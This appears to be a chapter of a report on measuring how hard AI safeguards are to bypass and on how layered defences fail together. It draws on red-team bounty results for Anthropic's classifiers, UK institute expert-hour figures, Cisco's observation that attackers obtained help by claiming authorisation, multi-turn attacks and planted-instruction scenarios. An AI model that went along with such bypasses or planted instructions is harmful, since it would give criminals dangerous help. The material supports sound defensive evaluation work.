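An evaluator who finds an attack still has to estimate how much it demands of the attacker. The Common Criteria is an international framework under which laboratories certify the security of IT products. Its evaluation manual, Common Criteria (2022), scores an attack on five factors and adds the scores to get the "attack potential" it requires.

| Factor | Points |
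|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, rising to 19 beyond six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
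| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds |

The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies of it they use up. If an attack totals 0 to 9 points, an attacker with "basic" potential can succeed. Higher totals require enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) or beyond-high (25 or more) potential. A product certified at the top level must withstand every attack that scores 24 or less.

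The manual gives the example of an attack on a login system that uses a pass number of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a run such as 7654. The evaluator assumes the worst case, four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible numbers. Removing the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026, so an attacker who tries them in turn needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures, but the count resets after five minutes, so the attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock. At 60 guesses an hour, the average attack takes about 42 hours.

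Scoring the attack looks simple. It takes forty-two hours, which is between a day and a week, so it gets 1 point for time. It gets 0 points for expertise, information and equipment, because a layman can do it with public information and standard equipment. Under the manual, the total of 1 is far down in the lowest band, so the login system fails.

The window of opportunity can be scored in three ways. Nobody guards the terminals, so an evaluator could call access unlimited and give 0 points, which produces the manual's total. But the manual's text describes the access as "easy", which earns 1 point and makes the total 2. The manual also limits easy access to less than a day, so an attacker who needs 42 hours at a terminal would have to count as moderate, for 4 points and a total of 5. All three totals fall in the same band, so the verdict doesn't change here, but near a boundary a disagreement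 of this size would decide whether a product passed.

The points are based on the judgement of experienced evaluators. Common Criteria states that they "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Adding the points treats the factors as separate, although Common Criteria notes that an attacker can often substitute one for another, for example by buying equipment to save time. It also states that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, can together justify a lower rating, because one may make another easier to exploit.

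GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips, compared the general points with those for smartcards. It noted that for software connected to a network, remote attacks matter far more than physical ones, developers patch regularly, and an attack that spreads to every device is catastrophic. An AI model served over the internet is much more like that kind of product than like a smartcard. The five factors are still a good checklist for such a model, even if the points need recalibrating.

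### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed measurements of an AI safeguard are those of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations against a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. They gave participants ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, described how the system was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that made the model answer all ten. They call such a method a universal jailbreak and worry about it more than isolated leaks because a novice building a weapon would need reliable help at many steps.

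A reply counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a version of the model without safeguards gave. Nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. Over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a test with other questions could have made the same classifiers look much stronger or weaker. Many of the best-scoring replies were long rather than useful, so the researchers concluded that testers had mostly exploited the grading.

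Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and add that testers may have overstated the hours used to calibrate the estimate. By the *N*/3 rule, a universal bypass would take testers like these at least 1,600 hours on average. But the 183 testers averaged only about 26 hours each, so the test is much better evidence of what many people can do in a few days than of what one person can do in a few months.

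The prototype was hard to bypass, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no commercial service could accept. The much better figures often associated with the paper, a 0.38 percentage-point increase in refusals and 23.7% more computation, come from a later system that covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested that system with automated attacks, and it stopped more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 4,720 hours apply to the prototype and the 0.38% to the later system, so quoting them together would wrongly suggest that one system achieved both.

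Cunningham and colleagues then tested four versions in a similar reward programme with eight questions. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight. The oldest version checked inputs and outputs separately, while the later ones checked each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Of these, worked on all eight questions | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
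|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers reported that the four universal bypasses of the oldest version took an average of 27 hours to find, almost exactly the average time each tester spent on the 2025 prototype. The oldest version followed the same two-classifier design but refused fewer than one request in a thousand. Either the lower refusal rate or the extra effort could explain why these testers succeeded where the earlier ones failed, and the published figures cannot separate the two.

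The production version has clearly become cheaper to run, and it annoys users little enough for a commercial service. The evidence that it is also harder to bypass is weaker than the falling counts suggest. At the oldest version's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average. Even if the new version were no stronger, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation assumes every attempt is independent, which makes the evidence for the new version look stronger. The comparison is also uneven. The versions protected different models, and before testing the last two, the researchers replaced half the questions, raised the rewards and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria.

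Specialists outside the reward programme found some universal bypasses for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort, so a zero in the table does not mean that none exist.

In the 2025 test, one report appeared to show a bypass of all the classifiers at once. In fact, the output classifier had detected the harmful text, but a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text) afterwards. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error, so the test has to include the software that acts on the classifier's decision.

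The Common Criteria points give a rough idea of how much the attacker's circumstances matter. Suppose the 30-hour bypass of the production version took an expert (6 points) less than a week (1 point), with public information and ordinary equipment. The testers had unlimited access, which adds no points, so the total is 7, in the lowest band. Now suppose the provider closes accounts so quickly that the attacker needs a hundred of them. If accounts count like copies of a product, access becomes difficult, which adds 10 points and moves the total to 17, in the moderate band. The classifier is the same in both cases, and most of the difficulty in the second comes from monitoring and response, so an assessor who has already listed those as separate layers shouldn't also credit that difficulty to the classifier.

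### Expert hours at the UK's institute

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists need to bypass a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required for two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. It also found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

The time needed to bypass a safeguard depends heavily on the kind of request. In the undated talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team said that companies had concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests, and that his team still needed only about ten minutes for some others. Across providers, the time for their latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The Star's newer article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that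 the team had recently obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

The times of six hours for OpenAI's safeguards and 30 hours in Anthropic's test don't show that OpenAI's are a fifth as strong, because the attackers and their tasks differed. The institute's team attacks AI systems professionally and wanted hacking advice, while the people in Anthropic's programme had mixed experience and needed detailed answers to several questions about weapons. The institute's figures are more useful for comparing models that the same team attacked for the same kind of request, as with the 40-fold difference. Even those comparisons are imperfect, because the team improves with practice. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses of the best-defended systems, which makes hours of human effort a less certain guide to how hard an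 attack is.

### What real attackers had to do

Experts who search for the strongest attack show what a safeguard can withstand, but criminals usually want the easiest attack that works. Evidence about criminals emerges when they leave prompt logs and agent settings behind. Cisco Talos' *why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* (2026), an August newsletter from Cisco's threat-intelligence team, mentions this kind of evidence.

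The team published its analysis of real attackers' prompts on 4 August. According to IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, the team found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Most of the time the attackers wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. Requests presented as security testing worked particularly well.

This fits the weakness of refusal training described earlier, because breaking into a network with the owner's permission is a legitimate profession and the model can't check whether a user has permission. A safeguard that takes experts hours to bypass for one harm can therefore take a criminal only one sentence to bypass for another. The sample is biased, since attackers who leave their logs where others can find them may be less careful than the rest, and careful attackers could be using better methods that nobody has recovered.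 But the careless ones are still relevant for judging ordinary crime, and they seem to have needed very little skill.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

Developers often measure a safeguard with a fixed set of harmful requests because the test is easy to run and repeat. Sharma and colleagues reran a 10% sample of their testers' prompts against several configurations. With both classifiers on, 0.5% of the attacks succeeded. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, since many of the prompts were poor attacks or had been reworded until they asked for something harmless. Counting only the attacks that could have worked, the classifiers let through roughly one in thirty, rather than one in 200.

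A more serious problem with a fixed test set is that its miss rate doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, meaning one who learns from earlier attempts and looks for the classifier's worst case. The bank's classifier from the first section let through 10 of 200 answers that contained another customer's details. Suppose that all ten were in Welsh. A customer who stumbles on this will ask every later question in Welsh, and the miss rate for that customer will jump from 5% to nearly 100%, although the classifier and its test score haven't changed. The 5% describes an attacker who picks at random from the test set and never learns.

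The test set also tends to resemble what the developer has already fixed. Developers collect known attacks, train the classifier on some of them or on close variants, and test it on others from the same collection. Sharma and colleagues tried to limit this by setting aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose earlier attempts had never entered the training set. These tests measure whether a classifier generalises to unfamiliar attacks, but not how well it stops attacks designed to beat it, because people wrote the attempts before the classifier existed or while they were attacking something else. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can fit a safeguard to a limited set of cases, and they call regular testing by human attackers essential.

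Even a modest change in the attacker's freedom can alter the result. In May 2026, Cisco's researchers tested 15 closed models from five American companies with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. *Cisco Research Shows Frontier AI Models Failing Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Bondarev, 2026) reports success rates as high as 88% and the researchers' view that single-prompt tests are structurally inadequate for judging real risk. The 88% is a maximum, so it is weak evidence about the typical model, but it shows that a score from single prompts may not carry over to a conversation, where the attacker can react to each reply.

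An adaptive test needs people or software that can see the safeguard's responses, enough time to use what they learn, and a reason to persist. For most of their programme, Sharma and colleagues told testers which answers had passed and let them try once more, which is more help than a real attacker gets. Fixed test sets are still useful for narrower jobs, such as checking that this week's version still blocks what last week's did.

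### After somebody publishes the bypass

The effort needed to find an attack can differ greatly from the effort needed to repeat it. The smartcard rules from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, score the two separately. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) gives points for identification, which is creating and demonstrating an attack, and for exploitation, which is repeating it on another card. It assumes that a different person carries out the exploitation by following a step-by-step script, possibly from the internet.

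Suppose an expert spends two months with specialised equipment to extract a secret from a card, using only public information and a few samples. ENISA's scale assigns this work 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, a total of 13 for identification. The expert then publishes a script that a layman can follow in under an hour with standard equipment, which adds 2 points for exploitation. The card's rating is based on the sum, 15, even though a layman with the script only has to do the part worth 2 points.

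The sum measures the difficulty of the complete attack, so a card issuer who expects the script to spread should look at the exploitation points alone. ENISA also recognises that the need to invent an attack becomes less of a barrier over time. When somebody develops a new type of attack that works on other products, evaluators count its development time towards those products' ratings only until a date that the certification authorities set. An old rating can therefore overstate a product's resistance even if the product hasn't changed.

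A bypass for a chatbot may be nothing more than text to copy. One tester spent 30 hours on Anthropic's production classifiers, but anyone who received the method would need only minutes and none of the tester's skill. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then update a classifier for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, so a published bypass keeps working on them. Anyone reporting how hard a safeguard is to bypass should therefore specify whether they mean the effort to discover a bypass or to repeat it. For a deployed system, they should also include how quickly the developer can make a published method stop working.

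### How the estimate for HAWK fell

Cryptographers state how hard their schemes are to bypass more precisely than anyone in AI safety does for safeguards. They estimate how many operations the best known attack needs and choose keys long enough to make that many operations infeasible. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, built to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate in a selection process run by the US standards agency, NIST. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (14 May 2026) listed HAWK among the nine candidates remaining after 18 months of evaluation.

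Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes a better attack on HAWK, which the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000 in model usage. The one researcher supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in HAWK's branch of cryptography. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

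A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its public release, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the release, according to Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). Anthropic had already shared the attack with the designers in June. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, calls the outcome encouraging because the evaluation process had worked. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user lost anything.

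The figure of 2^64 measured the work required by the best attack anyone had thought of, rather than a property of HAWK itself. Two years of expert review had made it less likely that a much better attack existed, but hadn't ruled it out. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry would allow a faster attack, but it wasn't known whether HAWK contained one that an attacker could find. Expert hours on an AI classifier give even weaker assurance, because they come from shorter tests and no mathematical argument supports them.

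The Common Criteria would not have helped, because its manual excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from the vulnerability analysis. NIST had been more cautious than someone relying on the number alone would have been. In May it named a fuller understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge, according to a message quoted in the public discussion *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

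## Calculating what several layers should stop together

A miss rate or a number of expert hours describes one layer. Before combining the figures for several layers, an assessor has to work out which layers must fail for the harm to happen, because a layer helps only with the cases that reach it.

### Which layers have to fail

The bank's assistant can show one customer another's details on the screen only if the rule, the classifier and the permission all fail. It can send them by e-mail if just the rule and the permission fail, because the classifier never checks e-mail. The bank therefore needs a separate joint miss rate for each route.

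Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate such rates for an imaginary insurer whose assistant answers questions from company documents. They assign each layer an illustrative, unmeasured chance of stopping each type of attack, then multiply the layers' chances of missing it. The table shows the share of attacks that get through as the insurer adds layers.

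| Attack | Model's own refusals | Plus input classifier | Plus output filter | Plus access control and a separate model for untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User types a hostile instruction | 40% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| A document contains a hostile instruction | 80% | 76% | 42% | 4.2% |
| User asks for a document they may not see | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The input classifier hardly affects the planted instruction because it checks the user's question, not the documents. Only access control stops the forbidden request, so an insurer with only the first three layers would have no protection against it. Once every layer is in place, an attacker who can choose will type the instruction directly. The relevant figure for that attacker is 6%, the weakest row. Averaging the three rows would make the design look safer than it is.

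### The product rule and its correction

When layers fail independently, their joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates:

joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would jointly miss 1%. If the layers are not independent, the exact result for two of them is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 when they fail independently, 1 when they miss exactly the same cases, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. For two layers that miss 10% each, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.4 adds 3.6 percentage points to the 1% that both would miss if they failed independently, so both miss 4.6%.

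| Correlation | Joint miss rate if each layer misses 10% | Joint miss rate if each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Wrongly assuming that layers fail independently produces a larger relative error when the layers are stronger. At a correlation of 0.4, the product rule understates the joint miss rate by a factor of 4.6 for the weaker pair and about 41 for the stronger pair.

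The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. But separate tests of two layers aren't enough to calculate ρ, and an assessor who has run both layers on the same cases can count the joint misses without the formula. It is mainly useful for estimating how often both layers would miss if the correlation were, say, 0.2 or 0.5.

A small correlation can also conceal a complete overlap. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the highest correlation that two unequal miss rates allow, with p₁ as the smaller:

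ρ max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

If one layer misses 1% of attacks and another misses 20%, the correlation between their misses can be at most about 0.2. At that value, the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection, even though a correlation of 0.2 looks mild.

With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine how often every layer misses the same case. Suppose three layers each miss half of all cases and every pair is independent. The share of cases that all three miss could still be anything from zero to a quarter, whereas multiplying their miss rates gives an eighth.

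### Separately built programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the answer most of them give. If two versions each failed independently in one of every thousand cases, they would fail together in one of every million.

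*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had tested extensively.

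Each version was very reliable on its own. Of the versions, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, and the published test statistic implies that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the versions had failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Even a weak correlation can make shared failures far more common than the product rule predicts. In one pair, a Virginia version failed 2,297 times and a California version failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have shared about two failures. They shared 325, about 150 times as many, although the correlation was only 0.22.

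About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programmers made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem without copying one another. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first each appeared in versions from both universities.

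The experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the arguments for independence were too weak to justify assuming it.

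*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions from the experiment, using a majority vote, were still ten times as reliable on average as single versions. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. A developer who builds one system gets only one group, which may be much better or worse than the average.

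The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many AI-written versions of a program from one specification. If one model writes them all, they probably have more in common than the programs written by 27 students did.

AI safeguards have shared weaknesses. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the same input can make both a model and its judge model fail if they come from the same family. They also warn that input and output classifiers may both fail on Telugu written in Latin letters, so miss rates measured in English can't be used to calculate the joint miss rate for an Indian service.

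### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically why separate development does not produce independent failures. Some cases are harder than others, and those that are hard for one developer are usually hard for others.

The 4.6% from the earlier example can arise in this way. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach two layers that have no parts in common. Of these, 850 are ordinary, and each layer misses 17 of them, or 2%. The other 150 are hard for almost any filter to catch, and each layer misses 83 of those. Each layer therefore misses 100 attacks, or 10%. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, both should miss fewer than one of the ordinary attacks and about 46 of the hard ones. That is about 46 of the 1,000 attacks, or 4.6%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4.

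In the general version, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on case x. Two separately built programs then have a joint failure rate of:

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared term is the product rule's estimate. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases. It can never be negative, so the product rule is correct only if every case is equally difficult, and otherwise gives too low a joint failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so independence would give a joint failure rate of about 0.003%. The true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Littlewood extends the reasoning to hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, where variable operating conditions take the place of variable difficulty.

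Developers can make layers fail together less often by deliberately making them different. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allows each program to come from a different development method, with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance of the two patterns then replaces the variance. If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

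Suppose half of the bank's risky answers are in Welsh and half are English tables. Classifier A misses 19% of the Welsh answers and 1% of the tables, and classifier B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If they fail independently within each type, only 0.19% of the risky answers get past both, about a fifth of the 1% that the product rule gives. The advantage disappears if an attacker asks for a table in Welsh and both classifiers do badly on it.

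Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call this deliberate matching of strengths to weaknesses "tailored diversity". They distinguish it from keeping development teams apart, which can at best approach independence. They also distinguish it from forcing the teams to use different methods without knowing which weaknesses will result. They apply the idea to intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack on a network. The two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair, because a slightly worse one may catch more of what the best one misses.

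Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. Such measurements also give an upper limit that holds whatever the correlation within each type:

joint miss rate ≤ the sum, over all types, of (share of attacks of that type) × (the lower of the two miss rates for that type)

The better of the bank's two classifiers misses 1% of the Welsh answers and 1% of the tables, so at most 1% can get past both. With only the overall averages, the bank could not have ruled out a joint miss rate of 10%. But the limit depends on the stated mix of types, and attackers choose their own mix.

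### Expressing the overlap as one number

Reliability engineers usually describe the overlap with the beta factor, the share of one component's failures whose cause also makes the other component fail. For two components that each fail with probability p, the joint failure rate is then approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The βp term is the contribution of common causes, and the squared term covers the remaining failures, which coincide only by chance. In the 4.6% example β is about 0.43, so roughly 43 of each layer's 100 misses come from a common cause. Yang notes that the beta factor does not express how many layers a design is worth, and proposes a count of "multiplication-equivalent layers" instead:

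n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. n is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the joint miss rate. In the example, n = ln(0.046) / ln(0.1), or about 1.34, so the second layer contributes about a third of what an independent one would.

The count can mislead when layers have unequal miss rates, because n is above 1 even if the weaker layer adds nothing. For the layers that miss 1% and 20%, g is about 4.5%, and if the weaker layer adds nothing, the joint miss rate is 1% and n is about 1.48. Yang therefore reports this minimum with every count, as well as a rescaled figure that runs from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence.

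A high count also doesn't mean good protection. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of attacks get the full count of 2, but together they still miss 81%. Yang uses the count to compare real safeguards for agents' actions, and warns that a count near 2 doesn't protect against an attacker who targets the cases every layer misses.

### Effort that adds and effort that multiplies

Miss rates are a useful measure across many separate cases. For one persistent attacker, what matters is the total work needed to get past all the layers, which depends mostly on whether the attacker can solve them one at a time.

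Suppose two barriers each let through one attempt in 100, so that getting past either one takes 100 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has passed the first barrier, and can reuse what worked, needs another 100 attempts for the second, or about 200 in all. An attacker who has to pass both in the same attempt, and learns nothing from failures, needs 10,000 attempts on average.

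Both totals assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that beating one barrier doesn't change the chance of beating the other. The larger total is especially sensitive to the second assumption. If the two barriers' failures have a correlation of 0.4, it falls from 10,000 attempts to about 246, and if whatever beats one barrier always beats the other, it falls to 100.

Whether the attempts needed to bypass each layer add or multiply often depends on how much feedback the attacker gets. The dishonest employee from the previous section sees every refusal and so needs closer to 200 attempts, while the outsider who plants text in a file and never learns what happened needs closer to 10,000. An error message that names the classifier responsible for a refusal lets an attacker work on the layers separately.

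Littlewood and Strigini use a group of servers to show how much the benefit of redundancy depends on the kind of attack. If the attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, N servers take N times the effort of one. If all the servers share a hidden flaw, attacking all of them takes little more effort than attacking one. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole group's results, the extra servers add no obstacle and give the attacker more targets.

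Layers can still deter attackers with limited resources when the effort needed to break each one only adds to the total. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied an electric motor whose controller receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels and acts on the majority. An attacker has to break two channels to forge readings. Gashi and colleagues assume that the attacker has narrowed the possible keys to a number small enough to search, that the keys are independent, and that the attacker recognises a correct key on finding it. Under these assumptions, attackers do best by concentrating on one channel until they find its key.

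Finding two different keys takes twice as long on average as finding one. But an attacker who can search only a fraction τ of the possible keys has a chance τ of finding one key and a chance of about τ²/2 of finding two. Searching a tenth of the possible keys gives a 10% chance of finding one and a 0.5% chance of finding two. An attacker willing to act on a 2% chance has to search 2% of the possible keys in a system with one key and 20% in a system with two, or ten times as many.

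The advantage shrinks when each channel is weak. For attackers who want a better than even chance of success and can put in the work to get it, the second key multiplies that work by only about 1.7 to 2. Gashi and colleagues conclude that using different keys helps mainly when protection is already reasonably strong.

### Whether probability applies to an intelligent attacker

Security specialists often object to all such calculations. They argue that equipment fails at random, whereas attackers act deliberately. For example, a burglar who knows that the back door is open will use it, so it would be wrong to put his chance of entering at 5%.

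Littlewood and Strigini reply that the objection confuses how a failure happens with when it happens. Software failures are deterministic, since the same input in the same conditions always produces the same failure. Engineers still describe them with probabilities because they do not know which inputs will arrive or which faults remain. Similarly, a defender does not know who will attack, when, or with what knowledge, and the attacker is uncertain about the system. Probability describes that uncertainty even when every action is deliberate. For one-off events, they interpret probability as strength of belief rather than long-run frequency.

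They accept that intent makes some difference. They suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion, because once somebody finds a hole, others may exploit it intensively until the owner closes it. They also accept that data on mass vandalism may support forecasts, but that statistical extrapolation to a one-off attack by a hostile government is close to impossible. In their view, the calculations are most useful for comparing designs and for exposing an expert's assumptions to criticism.

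The reply justifies using probabilities, but it does not show that a test set's miss rate is the right one to use. The two layers in the difficulty example jointly miss 4.6% of all attacks but about 31% of the hard ones, and an adaptive attacker will learn to send only hard attacks. A defender can still reason about the chance that somebody finds a reliable bypass within a year, but the 4.6% figure is of little help in estimating that chance.

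### One strong layer or several weak ones

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks are as good as one that misses 0.1% only if they are independent. With the mixture of ordinary and hard attacks described above, the three would together miss about 2.5%, and the developer would need nine such layers to get below 0.1%.

The case against many weak layers is stronger when the attacker is very capable. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that such an attacker may get past every layer below a certain strength with little extra effort. For example, no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out a state's hackers who have a flaw that no defender knows about. A company would then do better to spend the money on one highly secure layer. A reader replied that safety engineers never treat several barriers as an excuse for weaker ones, and that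 they add barriers because even a very good one is imperfect. OscarD answered that budgets are limited and that somebody has to choose.

More layers also make a system harder to understand. OscarD notes that interactions between layers can hide mistakes and give attackers more to exploit. Aircraft makers have disagreed over a similar drawback. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used differently written versions of its flight-control software, while Boeing decided against this for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements.

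The best argument for adding a modest layer to a strong one is that the claim about the strong one may be wrong. Suppose a developer argues that a layer misses only 0.1% of attacks, but an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument contains an error and the layer stops nothing. The assessor should then expect a miss rate of about 5.1%, nearly all of it from the possible error. Adding a second layer that misses 10% of attacks, and whose failures are unrelated to that error, reduces the expected miss rate to about 0.5%. Spending the same money on lowering the first layer's claimed 0.1% would barely change the expected miss rate.

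This calculation supports pairing a strong layer with a simple layer of a different kind, but not stacking similar weak layers. It also assumes that the second layer works against the attacker in question. If the attacker can easily bypass that layer, the expected miss rate stays at 5.1%.

### When another layer creates another way in

Even a layer that works can raise a different risk. An attacker must break two of the motor's three channels to forge a reading but only one to steal information, so each extra channel can help protect the data's integrity while endangering its confidentiality.

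Gashi and colleagues found no such conflict when the channels use different keys. An attacker searching for a key does best to concentrate on one channel, so the chance of stealing information is the same with three keys as with one.

Buying the encryption from several suppliers makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. Suppose five products are on the market, and one has a serious flaw that attackers know about and the buyer does not. If the buyer uses one product for all three channels, there is a 20% chance that attackers can both read and forge the data. If the buyer uses three different products, at most one channel has the flaw, so attackers cannot forge the data on a majority of channels. But the chance that one channel leaks information rises to 60%.

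Using three products therefore reduces the risk of forgery by 20 percentage points and increases the risk of a leak by 40. The trade is worthwhile only if forged data would do more than twice as much harm as leaked data. If three of seven products are flawed, forged data would have to do more than eight times as much harm. For a motor that can injure people, Gashi and colleagues expect that it usually would.

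The bank might reach the opposite conclusion. A second classifier from another supplier could catch answers that the first one misses, but if it runs on the supplier's servers, another company receives customers' account details. The bank wants to prevent disclosure, so it has to compare the leaks the new classifier would stop with the leaks its supplier could cause.

### False alarms accumulate

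A harmful request gets through only if every layer on its route misses it, but a harmless request fails if any one layer blocks it. Five independent layers that each block 2% of harmless requests would together block 9.6% of them (1 − 0.98⁵). For the insurer's system, Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that the input and output filters together would wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

Correlation between layers lowers the combined false alarm rate. If all five layers flag the same harmless requests, the total stays at 2%. Replacing similar classifiers with very different ones to reduce joint misses may therefore increase false alarms, because the new classifiers will also flag different harmless requests.

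A developer can also have the system block a request only when several layers flag it. The table compares the options for three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks and block 2% of harmless requests.

| The system blocks a request if | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer objects | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two object | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three object | 27% | 0.0008% |

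Claude Code's action classifier works like the last row, but with two checks instead of three. Its slower check can remove false alarms but can't catch an attack that the quick one missed, so counting the checks as two layers and multiplying their miss rates would give a combined miss rate far below the true one.

For agents, even a modest rate of false alarms per action becomes a large one over a whole task. If a coding agent proposes 50 harmless actions per task, and each independently has a 9.6% chance of being blocked, more than 99% of its tasks will have at least one false alarm. At 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured with both checks running, about 18% will.

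## Testing whether layers fail together

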